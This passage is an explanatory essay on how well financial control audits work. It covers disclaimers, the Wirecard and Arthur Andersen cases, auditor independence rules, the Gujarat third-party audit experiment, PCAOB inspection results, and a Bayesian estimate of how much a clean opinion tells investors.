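Companies and auditors usually treat missing evidence as grounds for an adverse finding. Management must conclude that its controls are either effective or not effective, and the SEC allows it to leave out only a few things, such as a business it bought during the year. Posner, a writer on securities law, notes in a summary of SEC guidance that even a missing report from a service provider does not justify an exception. Management must then decide whether the gap is serious enough to call its controls ineffective. The auditor also needs less evidence to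 conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. An auditor that disclaimed an opinion in 2016 cited incomplete documentation, but Audit Analytics says such a gap would normally justify calling the controls ineffective.

Companies can also often fix the problem. If the finance director starts keeping notes in September, the auditor may have enough interviews to test before the year-end opinion.

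A less reassuring explanation is that auditors accept weak substitutes because a disclaimer is so unwelcome. SEC staff expect disclaimers on controls to be rare and want to discuss them before the company files. A disclaimer on the accounts is worse for the company, because the SEC treats the annual report as late and the company can lose access to a quicker way of selling new shares. The number of disclaimers does not reveal how often auditors give in to this pressure, because those cases would appear as clean opinions.

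Disclaimers are easier to find where the audited body can survive one. The US Defense Department has no stock-market listing to lose. It failed its annual audit for the ninth year in a row in November 2026, when its auditors gave no opinion on the department-wide accounts for lack of evidence, according to the International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. In the previous year's audit, the department could not supply reliable data to verify the existence or value of a pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter, according to Noury (2025), *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*. Auditors also disclaimed opinions on some 403(b) plans, a type of US pension plan, because employers could not trace old contracts. Belfint's *Disclaimer of Opinion Removal Analysis* notes that the Department of Labor had promised not to reject a plan's filing solely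 because of a disclaimer. In both cases the records were also unusually poor, so the authorities' tolerance only partly explains the disclaimers.

### Wirecard's bank balances

To verify cash, an auditor normally asks the bank to confirm the balance and reply directly to the auditor, so the company has no chance to alter the reply.

The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have large sums in accounts run by a trustee in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank OCBC directly about those balances in its audits for 2016 to 2018. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Neither source was independent of the claim EY needed to check, so their agreement did little to confirm it, and more documents from the same trustee would have added very little.

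By 2020, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents naming them were false. Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard became insolvent that month after disclosing that the cash and half its revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). EY's earlier opinions were on the accounts rather than on controls, but an auditor of controls can make the same mistake by accepting documents from the people whose honesty is in question.

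Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, such as listed companies. Seven other auditors avoided a decision by giving up their licences. The Irish Times reported that the regulator did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The regulator's public statement does not describe the evidence that the auditors had accepted.

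Investors have struggled to recover money from EY. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court confirmed that they could not pursue EY in the collective case over Wirecard's false accounts, because it was Wirecard's management that had published the accounts, including EY's opinions. Individual suits remain possible, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The investors' law firm, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, says in *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) that the court also indicated that EY is liable only if it caused harm intentionally and in breach of public morals. The firm believes it can prove this, but it has an interest in saying so.

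### Limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

If the law does not require a full opinion, a company can hire an accountant for a narrower engagement. ISAE 3000 and the AICPA's attestation standards govern most of this work. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts, and the AICPA is the US accountants' institute.

In a limited assurance engagement, the accountant does less work than reasonable assurance requires. US accountants call this a review when the subject is a set of accounts. The accountant mainly questions management and compares figures, and the report must state that a review is "substantially less in scope than an audit", according to Caseware's *Review report required elements matrix*. Comparing figures can reveal an odd profit margin but gives little evidence of whether a clerk matches invoices. The AICPA does not allow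 reviews of internal control. ISAE 3000 permits limited assurance on controls, but an accountant may not switch to it just because the evidence for reasonable assurance is missing.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without an opinion. At the logistics company's warehouse, the accountant might report looking for 40 pallets on the stock list and finding 38. This is more informative than a vague assurance, and the reader can judge how serious two missing pallets are. But the result depends on who chose the steps. If the company picked 40 pallets from its best-run aisle, an accurate count could still mislead the reader. Issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, use such reports, according to the Center for Audit Quality.

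An accountant also needs suitable criteria before agreeing to give any assurance. Under the AICPA standards, these must be relevant, objective, measurable and complete, so that different accountants would reach similar conclusions. ISAE 3000 has a similar list and also requires criteria to be understandable. "The warehouse is well run" is not a suitable criterion because two accountants could disagree about it indefinitely. "Two employees sign for every pallet that leaves" is measurable but incomplete as a criterion for protecting stock, because it doesn't cover what happens to goods inside the building.

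Criteria must be complete because a company that writes its own could otherwise choose only those it already meets. For control audits of listed companies, the SEC addresses this by requiring a recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including public comment. An accountant who examines a newer subject may have no such framework.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an auditor has done and what the auditor was responsible for doing. A limited assurance report is easy to misread because the phrase "nothing came to our attention" sounds reassuring no matter how thoroughly the accountant looked.

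Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness and that accountants report every weakness they find. If full audits find 70, then 30 of the 930 favourable reports are wrong, or 3.2%. If limited assurance engagements find only 20, then 80 of 980 are wrong, or 8.2%. A reader who treats the two kinds of report as equivalent would underestimate the error rate by more than half. (The detection rates are invented.)

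*The Impact of Section 302 and 404(b) Internal Control Disclosures* (Church and Schneider, 2016) reports an experiment on how investors react to bad news about controls, which is a separate question from whether they make this mistake. Managers' quarterly disclosures reported no deficiency, a significant deficiency or a material weakness, and annual disclosures included the auditor's opinion on controls. This design compares findings of different severity. To measure the gap between assurance levels, researchers would have to keep the finding the same and vary only the amount of work behind it.

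The Center for Audit Quality (2023) told the PCAOB that auditing standards should be clear about the level of assurance and its limits, because investors may form expectations from the standards. Clearer wording would help readers, but audit firms also benefit when the public expects less of them.

Readers can also take a report to be worse than it is. The Defense Department's auditors issued disclaimers because they could not tell whether the accounts were accurate, but headline writers call these "failed" audits, which suggests that the auditors found the accounts to be false.

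## Whether auditors report what they find

An auditor who finds a material weakness still has to report it, and the client would nearly always prefer a clean opinion. Whether the auditor reports it is the second factor in DeAngelo's formula, and it depends mostly on independence. Under detailed rules, US auditors declare at least once a year that they are independent. But the company they audit chooses them and pays their fees.

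### What auditors declare about their independence

The main rules on auditor independence are in the SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), which accountants call Rule 2-01. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement. In applying this test, the SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor check its own work, or has it act as the client's manager, employee or advocate.

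Rule 2-01 also bans particular relationships. The audit firm, the people involved in the audit and their immediate families may not own any of the client's shares. A member of the audit team generally has to wait at least a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. The fee may not depend on the auditor's findings. The firm also may not sell the client certain other services:

- bookkeeping, valuations and actuarial work
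- designing or running its financial information systems
- internal audit work on its accounts or accounting controls
- management functions and executive recruitment
- investment banking, legal services and expert testimony on its behalf

The ban on the first three groups has an exception for work that the auditor will clearly not have to audit later. The exception would not cover designing the wholesaler's payment software, because the firm would later have to judge whether its own design was sound. For the same reason, under the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, a firm that designed or implemented a client's controls over financial reporting is not independent of that client.

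Rule 2-01 requires the lead and concurring partners to step down after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, to stop them from growing too close to a client. Some other partners on the audit can serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. The firm can keep the client indefinitely.

PCAOB Rule 3526 requires an audit firm to write to the client's audit committee at least once a year, describing every relationship that might reasonably be thought to bear on the firm's independence and affirming that it is independent. The firm must also discuss these relationships with the committee. It must make similar disclosures before taking on a new client.

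The rule does not require the firm to send any of this to investors. The firm states in its published report that it must be independent of the company, but a reader cannot tell from that statement which relationships the firm disclosed or how the committee judged them.

A firm that breaks the independence rules can remain the auditor if the firm and the audit committee both decide that the audit should continue. The firm has to summarise each violation for the committee. PCAOB staff issued guidance on such cases in 2019, partly because inspectors had found deficiencies in what firms told audit committees, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019).

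Publishing the letters would help investors, but it would not show for certain whether an auditor is independent. The SEC explained in 2000 that independence is a state of mind, which other people can generally judge only from external facts. A partner who has no shares in a client and no other business with it may still badly want to keep the client.

Auditor independence rules may soon change. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in May 2026 that the PCAOB does not need independence rules of its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). A month later he denied that the SEC wanted to weaken independence, as Ho (2026) reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. One reason he gave for reviewing the rules is that accounting firms are being bought into by private equity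 firms, whose interests could conflict with an audit.

### Why the client's money matters

A client can reward a clean opinion by hiring the same firm again next year, though it cannot legally pay extra for one. Rule 2-01 stops audit partners from earning money by selling a client other services, but does not stop their firm from rewarding them for keeping the client. The client's audit committee, not its management, must approve the auditor's engagement. This helps when managers want to hide something, but the committee's members are directors of the same company and may also fear an adverse opinion.

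Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from the wholesaler and $500 million from its other clients, and would certainly lose the wholesaler if it reported the weakness. Suppose also that a tenth of its other business would leave if the public learned that it had kept quiet. (These figures are invented.) The firm gains financially from silence if

profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

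The firm would lose $50 million a year if exposed, so staying silent is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 2%. DeAngelo trusted large firms because they have more to lose. However, the partner in charge of the wholesaler's audit may have more reason than her firm to stay silent. If most of her income comes from that client, she loses a great deal by reporting the weakness, while her colleagues would bear most of the losses from a scandal.

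Reputation, lawsuits, licensing and inspection are supposed to deter auditors from staying silent about what they find. They work by raising either the chance that an auditor's silence is exposed or the loss the auditor suffers if it is.

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of losing everything

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost its clients after Enron collapsed, as the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. It stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002. The damage to its reputation was only part of the cause, because prosecutors had also charged the firm that March with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. We can't know how many clients would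 have stayed without the prosecution.

The possibility of such a loss also did not stop Andersen's partners from approving the accounts of Enron and WorldCom. They may have thought exposure was unlikely, or may not have realised how bad the accounts were.

Andersen's collapse also made the threat less believable for the firms that remained. Scholl argues that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. Hohl said in 2026 that large multinationals can use only the larger firms, and that one company's audit committee had told him independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Regulators will therefore hesitate to take away a large firm's licence. EY's temporary ban after Wirecard, for instance, covered only new audits.

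Fines can be small. According to Scholl, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000, less than one year's profit from the wholesaler in the example above. Lawsuits by investors can cost much more, but nearly all the cases that Rajgopal and colleagues studied ended in settlements, so other clients cannot tell whether the auditor knew about the problem.

The PCAOB can also discipline auditors. On 30 September 2026, a federal court ruled in its favour in a challenge arising from proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). But earlier that year, the PCAOB restricted the naming of audit clients in settled cases (Gibson Dunn, 2026, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*). Investors may therefore learn that a firm did a bad audit without learning which company's accounts or controls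 it had approved.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit. Normally the factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollutants, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

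The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

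Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put about half of 473 plants under a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
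3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

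Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The re-checks found that 59% did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

The reform changed this greatly. The table covers all the air and water pollutants compared, and its percentages come from the study's statistical estimates.

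| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. A breach, in DeAngelo's terms, is here a reading above the limit. If the re-checks were accurate and auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a breach, auditors found and reported about 35% of breaches under the old system and about 86% under the reformed one.

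These percentages combine both of her factors. An auditor who invents a reading has not discovered anything to hide. If the plant is paying for a favourable report, the auditor has no reason to spend money on measurements. A lack of independence can therefore reduce the probability of finding a problem as well as the probability of reporting it.

Some audit firms worked under the reformed and unreformed systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The difference in reporting therefore did not arise only because better auditors moved to the reformed system. It is also unlikely to have arisen only because auditors had more money, since a richer firm could have done better work at all its plants.

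### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution at plants under the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

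The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Plants just above the limit had little reason to clean up, because the regulator seldom punished them severely. It issued closure notices or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of actions against plants at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports led to reductions almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

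Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

Random assignment of plants to the reform shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant got every part. Testing the random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks in separate groups would have required many more plants.

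The evidence on the bonuses, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that audit firms became more truthful about plants under the old system after the colleges unexpectedly re-checked one of their clients in that group.

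Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, re-checks would give only weak incentives, because a firm with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Without re-checks, auditors could take higher pay and keep inventing readings. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

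It is also unclear how far the results apply to company audits. A new financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning one for longer than a year. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Gujarat's experience with auditor rotation applies fairly directly here. It already had a three-year limit on how long a firm could audit a plant, and the reports were still false. Rotation can break up a cosy relationship, but if the client chooses the replacement, the new firm has the same reason to please it. When Congress was considering Sarbanes-Oxley, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

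### Bias that the auditor does not notice

An auditor who made up a reading in Gujarat presumably knew it was false, but independence rules also have to deal with honest auditors. Cook (1950), in a speech for the SEC, said that guarding against unconscious bias was by far the most important purpose of its rules. He said that an accountant with complete integrity may not recognise what is influencing his judgement.

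Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, harsher penalties may achieve little, since an auditor who sincerely believes an opinion is right has no reason to fear being caught. The Gujarat results are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because the same audit firms reported very differently once their incentives changed, though they were reporting pollution readings, which leave little room for sincere disagreement.

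Grading a control deficiency leaves much more room for judgment. In the wholesaler's case, the grade depends on whether it is reasonably possible that 7% of small invoices are wrong. A partner who hopes to keep the client might honestly judge the chance to be remote, and an inspector would find no false statement in her file. Changing who hires her could reduce the temptation to grade leniently, but re-checking her grade could show only that another accountant disagreed.

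### Credit rating agencies before 2008

The credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when clients pay the licensed assessors who judge them. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid agencies to rate the safety of those securities. According to Scholl, if an agency's analyst refused to give a security AAA, the highest rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The resulting ratings did not match the risks. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

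Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise suggest that poor analysis was only part of the problem with credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff therefore had a better idea of the risk than the agency gave its customers. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

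In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that banks would pay for ratings upfront, so a bank could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a rating it disliked. The bank could still go to another agency next time, just as a company can still change auditors under the ban on contingent audit fees.

### Are audit firms any different?

Defenders of the audit market can reply that auditors face much stronger checks than the rating agencies did. Investors regularly sue auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley also created the PCAOB, which inspects their work, but did little about rating agencies beyond ordering a report on them.

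The part of this reply about lawsuits is fairly weak. The main fault of suits against auditors, as with the agencies' penalties, is that they come years after the auditor is paid. The Wirecard investors are still trying to recover money from EY for audits that began a decade ago. Investors also need a visible loss to sue over, so they have little basis for a suit if an auditor conceals a material weakness and no large error follows.

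Inspection is a better reason to expect auditors to report what they find, and the Gujarat experiment partly supports this argument. Under the old system, auditors could lose their licences, but the regulator barely reviewed their reports, so the threat did not keep them honest. US auditors know that a PCAOB inspector may open their files. This raises their chance of exposure, and rating agencies faced no comparable inspection before 2008.

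But the American system combines inspection with client choice, and the Gujarat study did not test that combination. The colleges in Gujarat also took fresh measurements. A PCAOB inspector who reads an auditor's file, by contrast, can see that a test is missing or that a conclusion doesn't follow, but may not notice a weakness that the auditor left out.

Inspections are changing too. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved amendments to the PCAOB's standard on audit firms' quality control, as Vien reported in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, plans to have inspectors spend less effort on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality control system. Hohl thinks this may be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. The new approach could be tougher if inspectors use it to find out why a firm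 keeps making the same mistake.

But it looks like a step in the wrong direction for the problem of auditors staying silent. Quality control procedures are internal controls run by the audit firm, and a partner can evade them just as a finance director can evade the wholesaler's. Inspectors need to look at actual audits to find out whether that has happened. In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. An expert whom the firm chose and paid would have had the same conflict of interest as any other auditor, but would at least have provided a second review.

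## How often clean opinions on controls prove wrong

Some clean opinions on controls are wrong, but nobody has directly measured how many. No regulator re-checks a random sample of US companies' controls the way the colleges in Gujarat re-checked auditors' pollution readings. The evidence comes from companies that later corrected their accounts, from PCAOB inspections, and from companies that don't need an auditor's attestation.

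### Restatements without a warning

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines companies whose restatements could be traced to a control weakness that already existed when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4% of them had disclosed a weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. The other companies and their auditors had said that controls were effective.

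The proportion also fell over time, so a drop in adverse opinions does not necessarily mean that controls have improved. Some adverse opinions come too late to warn anyone, because the weakness may come to light only when someone discovers a material error.

Companies were more likely to report an existing weakness if their auditors put in more effort, which fits the discovery half of DeAngelo's formula. They were less likely to report one if they paid the auditor more for non-audit work, which fits the reporting half. These are only correlations. A complicated company might buy more services from its auditor and also have weaknesses that are harder to find.

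Clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report their weaknesses, although DeAngelo expected large firms to deserve more trust. Rice and Weber are cautious about this result because auditors also influence which companies restate. If a large firm prevents most of the errors its clients would otherwise publish, its clients in the sample will mainly be those whose errors it failed to prevent.

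Regulators seem unlikely to penalise a company for failing to report a weakness. In a follow-up study, which the American Accounting Association summarised, Rice, Weber and a colleague found no evidence that regulators enforced section 404 against such companies. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to be penalised, even when the misstatement was probably intentional.

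### Why a third is not the catch rate

The 32.4% figure could be higher or lower than DeAngelo's Q, the chance that an auditor both discovers and reports an existing weakness. This is because the sample contains only companies that restated, and reporting a weakness can change the chance of a restatement.

In an invented example, 100 companies have a material weakness. Auditors report 60 of the weaknesses, and most of those companies repair their controls in time, so only 6 of them restate. The other 40 companies receive wrong clean opinions, and 12 of them restate. The auditors caught 60% of the weaknesses, but a researcher who looked only at the 18 restatements would find that a warning preceded a third of them, and might conclude that auditors catch a third of weaknesses.

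Now suppose that auditors report only 20 of the 100 weaknesses, but then search those companies' accounts so thoroughly that 10 of the 20 restate. Of the other 80 companies, 20 restate. A third of the 30 restating companies had again reported a weakness, but this time auditors caught only 20% of the weaknesses.

After a large error, it is easy to call a gap in controls a material weakness, even if it looked minor at the time and the auditor made a reasonable judgement on the evidence available. Rice and Weber also acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never lead to a restatement.

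### What PCAOB inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's work without waiting for errors to appear in the client's accounts. They list an audit in Part I.A of their report on the firm if they conclude that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts, its opinion on controls, or both.

PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that 39% of inspected audits had such a deficiency in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The PCAOB's most recent results, published in August 2026, cover only the six largest firms: the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), BDO and Grant Thornton. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the Big Four's combined rate, and the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026) gives the average for all six.

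| Inspection year | Big Four | Six largest firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 13% | not yet available |

The figures for the largest firms are the most relevant to opinions on controls, because most companies that need such an opinion use firms in the big international networks, while many clients of smaller firms are exempt. The Big Four also had low rates in 2020 (12%) and 2021 (16%), according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, but their rate then rose to 26% in 2022.

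Most of the deficient audits listed in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) involved insufficient testing of controls. In 21 of the two firms' 31 deficient audits in 2024, and 6 of their 11 in 2025, the auditor had selected a control but not sufficiently tested its design or operation. Inspectors cited a standard 27 times in Part I.A of the 2025 reports, and 19 of those citations were to AS 2201, the standard on control audits.

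The PCAOB staff give examples of what auditors get wrong:

- They tested a control partway through the year and did nothing to cover the remaining months, not even asking whether it had changed.
- They tested a manager's review without finding out what she did to check the assumptions in front of her.
- They accepted a control that relied on a computer-generated report without testing the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness.
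- They found a deficiency but relied on a compensating control that did not cover all the same risks.

### Unsupported opinions and wrong opinions

An unsupported opinion can still be right if the company's controls happen to be sound. When inspectors find a deficiency in an audit, the audit firm often does more work, which may confirm the original opinion or reveal a weakness the firm missed.

The inspection reports on EY and KPMG give a direct but small count of wrong opinions. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors reviewed 335 EY and KPMG audits that covered controls as well as accounts. The reports mention two cases, both EY audits inspected in 2023, in which the inspection led the firm to change its opinion on controls to adverse. In two more EY audits, inspected in 2024, the firm added material weaknesses to its report on controls.

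Two changed opinions in 335 audits is 0.6%, but this is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the error rate. Inspectors review selected parts of an audit. They work from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to management or the company's books, and often cannot tell whether a material weakness exists.

The same problem affects a statistic that the audit firms' representatives often cite. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a restatement. This is good evidence that inspections seldom uncover materially wrong accounts, but much weaker evidence about controls, because a company can have a material weakness without any error in its accounts.

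The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, so the deficiency rates above probably overstate the rate among all audits. In 2024 inspectors expected to put about 37% of the risk-based selections in Part I.A, but 19% of the random ones. The year before, the two rates were almost the same, at 40% and 39%.

In 2025 inspectors randomly chose 24 audits at EY and KPMG and listed none of them in Part I.A, where they report deficient audits. Under the attribute sampling formula, 24 clean results rule out a deficiency rate of about 12% or more at 95% confidence. That is encouraging, provided the inspectors would have recognised a deficient audit.

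### Are the 2025 results too good?

EY had 22 deficient audits out of 59 in 2023, 18 out of 64 in 2024 and 3 out of 64 in 2025. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's combined deficiency rate to 14–17% in 2025, about twice the published 8%.

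Kramer suspects the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating all four on the same day a year earlier. It had published a study of what the firms had done better for the 2024 results, but did not do so this time. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the drafts, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

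His doubts are reasonable, but at least part of the improvement is probably real. Deficiency rates had already fallen in 2024, under the previous board, and the rate for randomly selected audits halved that year. A company's audit committee could help settle the matter by asking its auditor for the draft findings, which audit firms may share with clients.

### What a clean opinion does to the odds

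Even without a reliable catch rate, it is possible to work out how much a clean opinion should reassure an investor under different assumptions. Let π be the share of companies with a material weakness, Q the share of those weaknesses that auditors catch and report, and f the share of sound companies that wrongly receive an adverse opinion. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

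P(weakness | clean opinion) = π(1 − Q) / [π(1 − Q) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

For illustration, suppose that 10% of companies have a material weakness and that auditors wrongly report one at 1% of companies that have none. Before reading the opinion, an investor should put the chance of a weakness at 10%. The table shows how the opinion changes that estimate.

| Weaknesses that auditors catch | Chance of a weakness after a clean opinion | Chance of a weakness after an adverse opinion | Share of opinions that are adverse |
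|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.0% | 79% | 4.2% |
| Two thirds | 3.6% | 88% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 90% | 8.9% |

If auditors catch a third of weaknesses, a clean opinion is of little use to investors, since it lowers the chance of a weakness only from 10% to 7%. If auditors catch 80%, it lowers that chance by more than three quarters. An adverse opinion is informative in both cases because false alarms are rare, so even auditors who miss most weaknesses are usually right when they report one.

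An investor cannot infer from the share of adverse opinions what share of companies with a material weakness auditors catch. In fiscal 2022, 7.6% of opinions were adverse, which matches the middle row, where auditors catch two thirds of these companies. But 7.6% of opinions would also be adverse if 20% of companies had a material weakness and auditors caught only 34% of them. About 14% of clean opinions would then be wrong, four times the share in the middle row.

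### Benefits and costs of attestation

An auditor who misses many weaknesses may still be worth paying if the audit makes companies report and repair others. One way to find out is to look at companies that don't need an attestation. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied small companies from 2007 to 2014. They estimated the savings by comparing how audit fees had grown at exempt and non-exempt companies since 2003, as freewritings.law (2018) explains. They then estimated the cost of weaknesses that exempt companies failed to disclose:

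- The exempt companies together saved $388 million in audit fees.
- Companies that left undisclosed weaknesses unrepaired lost $719 million in operating performance.
- The market value of companies with undisclosed weaknesses was $935 million too high until the bad news came out.

Adding the last two figures together would be wrong. The $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices, which mostly moves losses from people who sold early to people who overpaid for their shares. The $719 million is closer to a real economic loss and is almost twice the savings in fees, though those savings leave out the time company staff would have spent preparing for the audit. The loss is also harder to estimate than the fees, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have performed if they had repaired their controls.

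McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, reached a more favourable view of exemptions. They studied a later SEC change that exempted some low-revenue companies from the attestation, and compared them, before and after the change, with companies just above the revenue limit. They found no evidence that the exemption led to more material weaknesses or misstatements. Few of the exempted companies bought a control audit voluntarily, which suggests that they did not think it worth the price.

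The misstatement result is useful evidence against the attestation, although errors can take years to surface. The material weakness result is less convincing because, without an auditor's opinion, the count depends on what management finds and discloses, so it could stay flat even if controls got worse. The companies' reluctance to pay for an audit is also hard to interpret, since managers bear the trouble while investors get much of the benefit.

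Attestation may also make borrowing cheaper, if lenders trust audited controls more. PwC (2017) told an SEC advisory committee about a 2014 study suggesting that attestation lowers companies' cost of debt and modestly raises compliance costs. Companies with an attestation also had higher credit ratings and valuations. PwC sells these audits. Companies that need one also tend to be larger, which could explain part of the difference in ratings.

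These studies don't settle whether the SEC should adopt its 2026 proposal to exempt companies with a public float of up to $2 billion. Ge and colleagues studied small companies, and McCallen and colleagues studied companies with little revenue. Many of the companies the proposal would exempt are much larger, so they can spread the fixed cost of an audit over more business, and their investors have more to lose if a weakness goes unreported.

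## Audits of technology companies' privacy, security and platform controls

Opinions on financial controls can be compared with the accounts. If a company's controls missed a large error, the company eventually has to correct its figures and report the dollar amount. A social network whose privacy controls fail has no equivalent figures to correct, and users may never find out who obtained their data. Accountants and consultants have nevertheless given opinions on privacy and security controls for years, often in the same words as opinions on financial controls.

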